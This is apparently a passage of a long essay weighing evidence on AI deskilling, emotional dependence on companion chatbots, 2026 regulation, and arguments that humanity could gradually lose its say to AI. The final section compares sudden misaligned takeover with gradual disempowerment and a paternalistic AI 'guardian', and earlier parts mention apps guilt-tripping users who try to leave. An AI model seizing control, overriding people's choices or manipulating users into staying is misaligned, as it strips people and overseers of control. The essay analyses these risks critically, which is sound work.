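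The study by Kosmyna and colleagues is good evidence that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT helps them write it, but headlines about damaged brains went much further. Lower engagement during a task doesn't show a lasting loss of ability, just as a recording of a man's leg muscles while he takes the lift can't show that his legs have weakened. To test whether the effect lasted, the researchers had people swap conditions in a fourth session, but only 18 took part, too few to settle the question.

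### Uses that preserved or improved learning

Some people learn more with AI than without it. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, described by Walker and colleagues, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject and wrote an essay on it, using either generative AI or traditional resources. Those with AI knew more about the subject immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who mainly asked the AI for explanations kept more of their gains than those who mainly had it draft the essay. However, this comparison has the same weakness as the table of programmers, because the students chose how to use the AI.

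Using AI during training may even improve doctors' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at six doctors and found that those who had learned colonoscopy with AI did better in their later independent work. With so few doctors, the result could easily reflect differences in talent or teaching.

The evidence is mixed for the common recommendation that chatbots give hints and withhold answers, as the tutor in the Turkish trial did. Cao and colleagues, also in the Stanford review, found that American college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the correct answer with an explanation than from one that began with encouragement and hints. A student may learn a lot from reading a good solution, provided she tries to understand it. Two other experiments tested making students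 try a task before they get AI, or having the AI step in when they seem to struggle, and neither found a significant benefit.

Requiring students to still show what they can do may matter more. In one trial in American middle schools, an AI tutor improved results on the practised material only when the mathematics platform required students to give three correct answers in a row before moving on.

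How people use AI also seems to depend on how easy it is to ask for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when asking was easier, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. Weaker players may have asked more often, which could explain part of the difference.

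Experience may help people choose better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice associated with AI went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions, where contestants can't use AI. Someone who knows she will have to compete without AI has a strong reason to use it to train rather than to replace training. Most students have no such contest ahead of them after their last exam, and neither do most adults.

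### The fear by the six tests

People who rely on AI could lose competence. A plausible explanation, which fits the experiments, is that people learn a skill through effort and mistakes, and a tool that removes these can also remove the learning. The effect varies a great deal. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in the Turkish trial, yet other students learned more with AI than without. Nobody knows how many people use AI to avoid practice they need, and there is little evidence about how long any loss lasts, since most experiments end within days. People can relearn many skills, though a child who skips years of practice may find it hard to catch up.

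People would endorse losing some skills but not others. Few sailors want to go back to navigating by sextant, but the lawyer who asked Anthropic's interviewer whether he was losing his ability to read by himself clearly didn't want to lose it.

Researchers have demonstrated that learners who let AI do their practice for them can learn less. Experts may also become less attentive when they work without their usual software, and years of relying on AI may leave many students with weaker skills. Both effects are plausible, but neither has been measured. The claim that AI is already destroying people's ability to think for themselves is speculative. The experiments tested mathematics, programming, essay writing and polyp detection, and none followed people for a year to see whether they had become worse at making decisions such as whether to leave a job.

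## Emotional dependence on chatbots and the limits of protection

The woman who resigned after asking a chatbot about her job no longer has colleagues to eat lunch with. She might start talking to the chatbot in the evenings, first about job applications and then about whatever is on her mind. If she enjoys this, few people would object. But suppose she begins to cancel dinners to talk to the chatbot, and resolves every Sunday to stop but opens the app every Monday. Her friends might want somebody to protect her, and she might answer that she is an adult and can talk to whatever she likes.

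### What counts as emotional dependence

Emotional dependence is an attachment marked by craving and loss of control. Attachment alone is much more ordinary. People grow fond of dogs, old cars and television characters, and miss them when they are gone. Heavy use can occur without attachment, since a translator may have a chatbot open for nine hours a day and feel only annoyance when it stops working.

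Addiction overlaps with emotional dependence, but a gambler can be addicted to a slot machine without feeling affection for it. The World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder, in which people lose control over their playing, put it before other activities and carry on despite the harm, usually for at least a year. It has no equivalent diagnosis for chatbot use, so people who speak of chatbot addiction are drawing an analogy.

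Suppose a widower talks to a companion app for two hours every evening and looks forward to it, but readily skips it when his daughter visits. He is attached to the app and uses it heavily, but he isn't dependent in this sense. A student who chats for only twenty minutes a night may be dependent if she can't sleep without it and has tried several times to give it up.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured emotional dependence by asking how distressed people felt when separated from a chatbot and how much they felt they needed it, and measured compulsive use separately. They also note that people who depend on the companion app Replika often believe it has needs and feelings that they must look after.

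For some people, the main problem is that they have nobody else to talk to. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, was sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". This person may still have self-control and lack only company, which taking the chatbot away wouldn't provide.

### Depending on a friend and depending on a product

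People need their friends too, and this usually makes them more autonomous. A friend can remind the woman what she used to care about, tell her she is being unfair to her sister, or introduce her to someone who is hiring. A friend also has a life of her own, so if she has to get up at six, she will end the conversation at eleven, which lets the woman sleep too. But a friend who sulks whenever the woman sees other people weakens her autonomy as much as any app could.

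Dependence on a product can also support autonomy. Someone with diabetes depends on insulin far more completely than anybody depends on a chatbot, and it allows her to do nearly everything else she wants. The effect on autonomy depends on whether the product makes the rest of a person's life easier or crowds it out. A shy man who rehearses a difficult phone call with a chatbot gains something if he then makes the call, but not if he keeps rehearsing and never calls.

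Companies often earn more the longer people talk to their chatbots, whereas friends have no such interest. A therapist who charges by the hour has a similar incentive, yet people can depend on a good therapist without losing their autonomy. But a therapist also has a professional duty to work towards the end of the treatment and can lose her licence for exploiting a patient, while the companies that make companion apps have no comparable duty.

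A company can also change or withdraw the companion, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an earlier study of Replika users who felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed their companions. Dependence on a chatbot can therefore support a person's autonomy only if the chatbot helps with the rest of her life and the company doesn't exploit her need for it. Users mostly have to trust the company not to do this.

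### How many people show signs of it

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, meaning attachment at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate corresponds to about 1.2 million people.

The 1.2 million figure is very uncertain. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who weren't dependent, two-thirds of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. The method may also have missed people who were dependent but didn't show it in their messages that week. And the figure covers a general chatbot, so it is weak evidence about apps sold as companions, where the rate is probably higher.

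### Loneliness as cause or effect

Surveys often find that people who use chatbots more are worse off. In a survey of over 20,000 American adults described by Harvard Kennedy School, people who used AI more had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability. This association alone doesn't show that AI made them unhappy.

The woman's case shows why this doesn't follow. She may talk to the chatbot because she is lonely, or be lonely because she talks to it instead of seeing friends. Or losing her job may have caused both, by taking away her colleagues and giving her more free time. More than one of these may be true, and each would produce the same correlation.

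*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed companion users twice and found that those who kept up the companionship had lower wellbeing later, apparently because they spent less time with other people. Surveying people twice gives some idea of what came first, but something else, such as a failing marriage, could still have led someone to use a companion app and later made him unhappy. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so a good many companion users are able to stop.

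Loneliness is also a poor measure of dependence. *Irresponsible Counselors* mentions a group that researchers called "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more signs of problematic use. If researchers had asked them only about loneliness, they would have concluded that these users were doing well.

### Trials that assigned people to chatbots

To find out what effects chatbots have, researchers have to decide at random who uses them. Fang and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

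People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after adjustment for their starting levels. Newspapers usually report this result, but it is only a correlation, because participants decided how long to talk. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned only the voice and the topic. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

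The comparisons of voices and of topics are more informative, though the differences were small. With time spent held constant, people who used either voice were less dependent than those who typed, and people given personal topics were less dependent than those who chose their own. This is surprising, since a warm voice and intimate questions might be expected to increase attachment. But the voices also led people to talk longer, by up to two minutes a day, so adjusting for time removes part of their effect. Their apparent advantage also disappeared among heavy users. Most participants showed little dependence, and the average after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

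MIT Media Lab also reports that people who tend to become attached in relationships, and those who saw the AI as a friend, were more likely to experience negative effects. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that an average across users may hide serious trouble for a few.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games, and found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This is good evidence against the idea that companions are addictive for everybody. It isn't much evidence about people who seek out a companion because they are lonely, and a trial of this size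 could easily miss a small effect.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away from people who already used it. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices. People in the two-week group received $80 if they complied.

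Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a small effect. A random person from the group that gave up AI would be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time. Those who gave up AI also saw people in person more often and felt they had more social support, but their mood, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

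This result is surprising because few of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially. Some wrote afterwards that they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues instead of using the AI. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier just by answering questions they would otherwise have asked each other. This loss of company bears only indirectly on autonomy.

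Two weeks after the trial, the people who had gone without AI for longer were still less lonely. They also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the trial. The questionnaire measured only how autonomous people felt, and only about 440 of the 625 participants answered this follow-up survey.

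The analysis also assumes that uneven dropout did not distort the results. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel better. Even so, this study is the best available evidence that ordinary chatbot use causes some loneliness, because participants were randomly assigned to the shorter or longer period without AI.

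### Deliberate use

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed 2,192 users of Claude in March and 624 of them again in September. How much people used Claude on its website and app had almost no relationship with their life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge or sense of capability. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that these measures were related to how deliberately people used it. The correlation was strongest for self-knowledge, at 0.36, so deliberate use accounted for about 13% of the differences between people in self-knowledge.

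This doesn't show that deliberate use makes people happier, because people who know what they want probably use most things deliberately, not just AI. Anthropic also wrote its own questions, and fewer than a third of the original participants answered the second survey. But the result is consistent with the distinction between heavy use and dependence. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that daily minutes of AI use made no difference to how much people benefited from giving it up, although people with older accounts benefited more.

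Only one of the four measures, how capable people felt, fell over the six months. The average fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found that rising use of Claude didn't explain the drop. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which can make them feel less capable.

### If people choose it and like it

Most of the participants in Anthropic's survey seemed content with how they used AI. In March, 86% called their use a deliberate choice, 76% felt in control of how much they used it, and 69% thought they could easily go a day without it. Such figures support an argument against protecting adults from companion chatbots:

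1. People who talk to companion chatbots choose to do so and like it.
2. When someone chooses something and likes it, she is exercising her autonomy.
3. To limit what she chooses, for her own good, is to override her autonomy.
4. So limits on companion chatbots override people's autonomy and don't protect it.

Most users, as far as anyone knows, choose these conversations and like them, but some don't. In the same survey, 38% said they sometimes turned to AI out of habit, and many people on the Reddit forum on chatbot addiction have relapsed. Liking a conversation is also weak evidence that it is good for someone, since Claude's users often gave high ratings to conversations that could have distorted their judgment.

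The claim that people exercise autonomy whenever they make a choice they like is harder to defend. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguishes choices that are voluntary enough from those impaired by ignorance, pressure or a disturbed state of mind. He thinks the state may stop people from harming themselves only if their choice is substantially impaired, or briefly, while it finds out whether the choice is impaired. The widower's choice is voluntary. The student who has tried repeatedly to stop resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and her choice to open the app is impaired even if she enjoys the conversation. A person who stays because the app answers her goodbye with a message meant to make her feel guilty falls between the two.

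John Stuart Mill is usually cited for the view that limits on adults are wrong. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that power may be used against a person only to prevent harm to others, and that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". But he imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the official should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

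Not every devoted user is too absorbed to reflect. The bridge example works because everyone knows what the man wants. Only the widower knows what he wants, and he says he wants to keep talking. Mill's exception fits the student much better, since she has said she wants to stop.

Whether a limit overrides autonomy also depends on whom it restricts. In a 1972 essay, Gerald Dworkin described paternalism as interfering with someone's freedom for reasons that concern only her own good. He distinguished "pure" paternalism, which restricts the people it is meant to benefit, from "impure" paternalism, which restricts others for their sake. A law that allowed adults one hour of chatting a day would be pure paternalism. A law against chatbots guilt-tripping users who try to leave would restrict companies, and users could still stay if they wanted to. A limit that a user sets for herself is neither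 kind of paternalism, since she has agreed to it.

Mill himself accepted some controls on people who sell alcohol, though not a ban on drinking, because he considered their interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil". The companies behind many companion apps have a similar interest in long conversations.

Dworkin went further than Mill and argued that rational people would agree to some paternalism as insurance, because they know that they are sometimes weak or badly informed. He had in mind decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse. He also suggested, in discussing Mill's view that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, that paternalism can be justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person. These arguments might justify protecting someone whose dependence on a chatbot has left her with no friends and no ability to stop, but they don't justify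 interfering with an evening spent on a companion app, since most of its effects seem reversible.

The argument therefore works against banning AI companions for adults or limiting how long adults can use them, but not against rules that require companies to tell people what they are talking to, stop companies from exploiting a user's wish to leave, or help people keep their own resolutions.

### The rules of 2026

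Several governments now regulate companion chatbots, and two American school districts limited students' use of AI in September 2026. The table lists their main measures.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | All users, with more for known minors | Notice that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; a procedure for suicidal users; break reminders for minors |
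| New York State, in force since November 2025 | All users | Regular notice that the chatbot isn't human; a procedure for suicidal users |
| China, in force since July 2026 | All users, with more for minors and the elderly | Measures against addiction; safety assessments; limits on content for minors |
| New York City schools | Elementary and middle school students | Ban on using generative AI |
| Los Angeles schools | All students | Moratorium on using generative AI |

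California's law hardly restricts adults. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a company that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. An adult gets a notice only if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot is human. New York's law requires a similar notice for everyone, at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues.

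Mill would not have objected to such notices, but they are unlikely to do much about dependence. They tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, which most people who are dependent on one already know. A break reminder that appears only after three hours would also never reach the student who can't sleep without her twenty minutes, or somebody who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every night.

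An earlier draft of California's law addressed the problem more directly. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging people to use them more. Lawmakers removed this requirement before the bill passed. It was impure paternalism under Dworkin's distinction, and it would have left adults free to talk as long as they liked. It seems easier to justify than a time limit and more useful than a reminder, although a court might have struggled to decide when a friendly question "encourages" use.

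China regulates dependence itself. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes rules for services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. The rules include measures against addiction for users of any age. The draft regulators published in December 2025 would have required companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, and to intervene when someone seemed addicted.

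Unlike the American notices, this addresses the people who most need help. But to find them, a company has to monitor its users' most private conversations, and a user who knows this may stop confiding in anyone. A cautious company would also intervene with the widower. An app could instead ask users now and then whether they are using it as much as they want to, and offer a limit to those who say no. This would miss people who deny having a problem, but leave the decision with the user.

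Just Security argues that the United States should learn from China and treat emotional dependency as a risk for every generation, since American state laws focus on children and suicide. Adults can become dependent too, but that doesn't mean they need the same rules as children. China's additional protection for the elderly is also questionable, because an eighty-year-old of sound mind has had longer than most people to find out what she values.

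### Children and adults

Mill restricted his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties", and nearly everyone agrees that children are different. A nine-year-old can't yet judge what a habit will do to her, and many of her values are still forming, so it means little to say she would endorse the habit on reflection. Protecting her now can preserve choices for her to make as an adult. Adults already decide how she spends most of her day, so a limit usually replaces one adult's decision with another's.

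This supports stricter rules for children even though there is little evidence that companions harm them more than adults. The trials by Fang and Zhao and their colleagues involved adults. Banning guilt trips in apps for ten-year-olds does the children no harm, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. But removing a chatbot altogether can harm a child. A fifteen-year-old whose parents would throw him out for being gay may have nobody he dares to ask instead.

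Protecting minors also requires some way to check users' ages. California's additional duties apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason to avoid finding out. Checking everyone's age would solve this problem, but adults would then have to identify themselves before discussing private matters, such as their marriages, with a chatbot.

The school limits are easier to defend than a general ban would be. Schools already decide whether pupils may use calculators in an exam, and they can reverse a decision the following year. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (September 2026) that New York City's ban stops after middle school, while the Los Angeles moratorium covers every student. New York's cutoff makes more sense if the aim is to protect abilities that are still developing. A seventeen-year-old in Los Angeles may vote or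 start work within a year, and will need practice using AI without depending on it.

Neither district's policy does much about emotional dependence, because a lonely child is more likely to talk to a companion chatbot at home than in class. The main argument for the limits concerns learning, where the evidence is mixed and the effects depend on how students use the AI.

### How well-grounded the fear is

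Emotional dependence threatens competence, because a dependent person loses some of her self-control. It could plausibly develop because chatbots are always available and companies profit from users' attention. The average effects measured so far are small, and OpenAI's estimate suggests that serious attachment to ChatGPT is rare, though it could still affect a million people. Many people stop using companion chatbots, but nobody knows how long dependence lasts in those who can't stop. The student already rejects her habit, while the widower would probably endorse his if he fully understood it.

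Some people become dependent on chatbots and struggle to stop, as shown mostly by their own accounts. It is plausible that ordinary use makes many people slightly lonelier, since one good trial suggests it. The claim that AI companions will leave a generation unable to form human relationships is speculative.

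## Whether humanity as a whole could lose its say

A town can lose control of its future even if nobody manipulates its residents and they all have plenty of options. Suppose the residents all like having a butcher, a bookshop and a café on the high street, but each finds it slightly cheaper to order online. Ten years later the high street is empty, which hardly anyone wanted, even though everyone chose freely.

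Collective self-government is a group's capacity to form shared aims, decide on them together and put its decisions into effect. The residents never decided anything about the high street together. Berlin pointed out that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of personal freedom, even though they would not be governing themselves. A group can also govern itself while restricting its members' personal freedom. If the town votes after a long and fair debate to close its centre to cars, it is governing itself, even though a florist who voted against the plan can no longer drive to her shop.

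People influence the institutions that shape their lives by working, buying, voting, protesting and choosing which songs and ideas to pass on. Humanity as a whole has never governed itself by a common vote, so its say consists of this influence. Some researchers fear that people will lose most of it to AI.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

When the woman from the earlier example resigned, her employer had to find someone else to do her work. That gave her a little power, and a million workers who threaten to leave together have a lot. If software could do all their jobs, threatening to leave would give them no power.

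Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this thought to culture and the state. Their argument has five premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people.
2. AI will be able to do nearly everything they need people for.
3. Competition rewards organisations that replace people and weakens those that don't.
4. When people lose influence over one system, it becomes harder for them to keep their influence over the others.
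5. At some point, people will be unable to regain what they have lost.

If all five are true, humanity could permanently lose its say without anyone having planned it.

The first premise covers more than jobs. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. Culture depends on people to write songs and to like them. Kulveit and colleagues make the very strong claim that societies have kept serving human interests "only because" they needed human participation.

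The third premise is why good intentions might not help. A firm that loyally keeps its human accountants has higher costs than a rival that replaces them with AI, and may go bankrupt. A foreign ministry that takes three weeks to analyse a treaty may feel it has to use AI if other countries' ministries use it to do the same work in an hour.

The fourth premise is meant to show why using one system to protect the others, for instance by passing laws that preserve jobs, could fail. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports the paper's analogy with the tobacco industry, which used its wealth to influence both politics and culture. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and it might also use AI to influence what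 they believe, which would make it harder for them to organise.

### Krook's guardian

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI far more intelligent than today's that acts in humanity's best interests. People let it decide for them because its decisions are better than theirs. A self-driving car with such a system might refuse to take someone to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night because the roads are dangerous. The system may be right about the roads, and she can insist on her freedom only by accepting a worse outcome. The same is true of her job, diet and choice of partner.

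Krook compares this to a conservatorship, an American arrangement in which a court appoints a guardian to make decisions for someone it considers incapable. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, though she toured the world during those years. In Krook's future, the whole human race has a guardian. People stop thinking critically, making decisions and caring for one another, and eventually lose the skills they would need to manage without the guardian.

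Krook doesn't show that this loss of skill would make the decline of autonomy permanent. He calls the decline "irrevocable" at the start of the essay, but later says only that relearning lost skills may take a long time. Deskilling also works differently in a society than in one person. A doctor who has become worse at finding polyps can learn from a colleague who hasn't, but if every doctor has lost the skill, there is no colleague to learn from. However, a society needs only some of its members to keep a skill. The US Naval Academy could bring back celestial navigation because some people could still teach it.

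Krook's assumptions are also in tension. He holds that nothing can adequately compensate people for losing their autonomy. If so, an AI that acted in their best interests would not take their autonomy away, and would teach them whatever they needed to manage without the AI. The story is more coherent if the AI serves people's health, income and comfort, and nobody has told it to value anything else.

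Britney Spears's conservatorship ended because a judge outside it had the power to end it. If everyone had the same guardian, judges would be under that guardian too, so there would be no outside judge to appeal to.

### How this differs from a takeover

The arguments of Krook and of Kulveit and colleagues don't depend on a misaligned system (one with goals its makers didn't intend) suddenly seizing power, as happens in the best-known stories about AI catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and says that no single agent or defining event causes it.

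| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Krook's guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI systems do | Pursue goals nobody intended | Mostly what their owners ask | What is best for people |
| How people lose influence | AI systems seize it | Institutions stop needing people | People hand over decisions, then forget how to make them |
| Would well-aligned AI prevent it? | Yes | Not by itself | No |

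In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. In the first, people have to avoid losing control to misaligned systems. If they succeed, they could still fail in the second, when they have to stay in control of the future even though AI outcompetes them at almost everything.

Evidence about one danger is therefore weak evidence about the other. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report found in February 2026 that existing systems weren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. Models have improved since. Even if that finding still holds, it does little to rule out the gradual route, because many systems that are each good enough to replace an employee would be sufficient, even if none could outwit humanity.

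The paper gives no probability or timetable. One of its authors, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, gave a probability in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, putting the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By doom he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values. If he based this figure on the five premises alone, he would have to consider each about 93% to 96% likely, given the ones before it, since 0.93⁵ is about 0.70 and 0.96⁵ about 0.82. He may also have had other disasters in mind. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer whose estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

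### The premises in late 2026

Countries that live off oil are the closest thing to a test of the first premise, because their governments can pay for themselves with the work of relatively few people. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a government's need for its people is probably one reason it serves them, but hardly the only one.

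The second premise has gained the most support. AI companies have gone furthest in using AI for their own work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that they now use their internal models throughout their organisations, including to develop new models and to automate safety evaluation and oversight. It adds that this already makes it harder for the companies to tell whether their oversight works.

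Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, such as making a program pass its tests, and its progress on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence about the agents they tested, but the premise concerns what AI will be able to do, and Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

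Employment data are harder to interpret. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American payroll records and reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to those in less exposed ones. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had changed earnings and working hours by no more than 1%. Both could be right, since firms may stop hiring beginners before they change anyone else's job. But both studies predate the AI agents of 2026. They also measure jobs and pay, while the argument is about influence, and an employer can keep paying a worker for years after it stops needing her.

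In many firms, AI has changed what people do without removing them. According to EconoTimes, a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries for an April 2026 report. In the uses of AI it examined, workers spent less of their time operating processes by hand and more of it supervising automated systems. The group found no consistent change in the skills workers needed.

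This is reassuring only if the supervisor can notice and stop a mistake, since otherwise she isn't really in charge. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in an August 2026 position paper that people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly may stop paying attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise. It is unclear from the MIT report whether this applies to the firms in the study.

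There is some evidence for the third premise. AI companies have automated part of their own oversight even though this makes the oversight harder to understand. This could be because they feared falling behind their rivals, or because their engineers just found it convenient. Supporting the premise properly would require showing that firms that kept people in charge lost business to firms that didn't.

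The fourth and fifth premises remain conjecture. Companies lobby for favourable AI laws, but they lobbied for favourable laws long before AI. Nobody has documented a case in which workers lost income to AI, lost political influence as a result, and then failed to stop further replacement. Nobody can observe in advance that a loss will be permanent.

### Voters, owners and pensioners

People would keep legal control throughout all this. AI systems can't vote or sit in parliament, shareholders can dismiss a board, and a legislature can ban a product. But legal control can still leave people with little real say. A minister whose AI systems draft the options, predict the consequences and summarise the objections would be in much the same position as the recruiter who sees only the applicants a program has ranked highest. Even so, legal control matters a lot, because people can use it to regain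 their say as long as some of them know how.

Owners might also keep real control while everyone else loses it, so that humanity would keep its say only through a handful of people. A company that could run its factories, legal work and security with AI would need the goodwill of very few people. This would be closer to the domination Pettit describes than to rule by machines.

A second objection is that states serve many people they don't need. They pay pensions to people who will never work again and care for children with severe disabilities, and most voters would be appalled if they stopped. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that voters expect to grow old themselves and have disabled relatives, and that workers pay for it all. A state that looks after a minority it doesn't need might behave differently if it needed hardly anyone. This is a fair answer, but if law, habit and conscience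 are also part of why states look after these people, it is too strong to say that states serve people "only because" they need them. Without "only", the argument shows that humanity could lose its say, but not that this is likely.

*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* instead questions the argument's starting assumption that institutions serve people well enough today to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, humanity has less influence to lose than the argument implies, but is also less able to stop the loss.

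### Resistance and delay

In the scenario, people lose their influence without much resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that worsens this loss but not feedback that would slow it. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect from AI as well as to what it does. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who expect AI to make them powerless may strike, form political parties or smash machines while they still have power.

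People have already resisted in some cases, such as the protests over GPT-4o and the limits on AI in American schools. But OpenAI eventually withdrew the model, and neither case involved a serious loss of profit or military strength.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily", because pressure on one system spreads to the others. Their answer explains how resistance could fail, but not why it would. Jedlička is right that the scenario needs an account of conflict, though conflict wouldn't necessarily end well, and he expects that it could be severe.

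Kapoor and colleagues reject the idea that AI will sweep institutions aside. They think how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), and factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. They see institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs serious reform.

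Slow change gives people time to see what is happening and respond. It is a strong objection to the prediction that humanity will lose its influence within five years, but a weaker one to the argument itself, which does not depend on how fast the change happens. A hospital that takes 25 years to replace its clerks still ends up without clerks. The slowness that delays the use of AI can also delay the laws that would keep people in charge.

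In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to picturing AI as a rival to humanity. They compare it to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise relations among people, and deny that it could lead to a "truly post-human bureaucracy". This is a useful correction, since people always own, train and use the systems. But people can lose control of a market or a bureaucracy even when it consists entirely of people, as the residents with the empty high street did.

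### AI as a help to collective decisions

AI could also help groups govern themselves better. In experiments that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published in 2024, British participants wrote their opinions on divisive questions, and an AI system drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

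A town could use something like this before its vote on cars, and might find a delivery hour for the florist that nobody had thought of. Residents could also ask a chatbot to explain a 300-page budget that only the treasurer used to understand. Such tools help people form shared aims and decide on them, which are two parts of collective self-government. They don't help with the third part, putting decisions into effect. If the council no longer depends on the residents for anything, it can ignore their statement.

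### What could be tracked

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that disruptions to individual autonomy could add up across economic, political and social systems and affect society as a whole. It calls these possibilities "highly speculative" and says methods to detect or measure such effects are lacking.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions, the amount of culture it produces and its use in policy and legal processes. The Singapore Consensus similarly calls for ways to measure how far and how fast AI is automating AI research. These measures would be useful, but they track how much AI does, not how much say people have left. Residents could have more say under a council that lets AI draft every bylaw but has whatever they dislike rewritten than under one that writes every word itself and ignores them.

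It would help to measure influence more directly. The table gives four possible indicators.

| Indicator | Worrying trend | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of government revenue that comes from people's work | A long decline | Governments change taxes for many reasons |
| How often policy follows what most people want | A decline, especially on AI | AI may have shaped what people want |
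| How often officials catch errors planted in AI recommendations | A decline | Officials may behave differently if they expect a test |
| How long an agency could do its job without AI | Ever shorter periods | The same is true of electricity |

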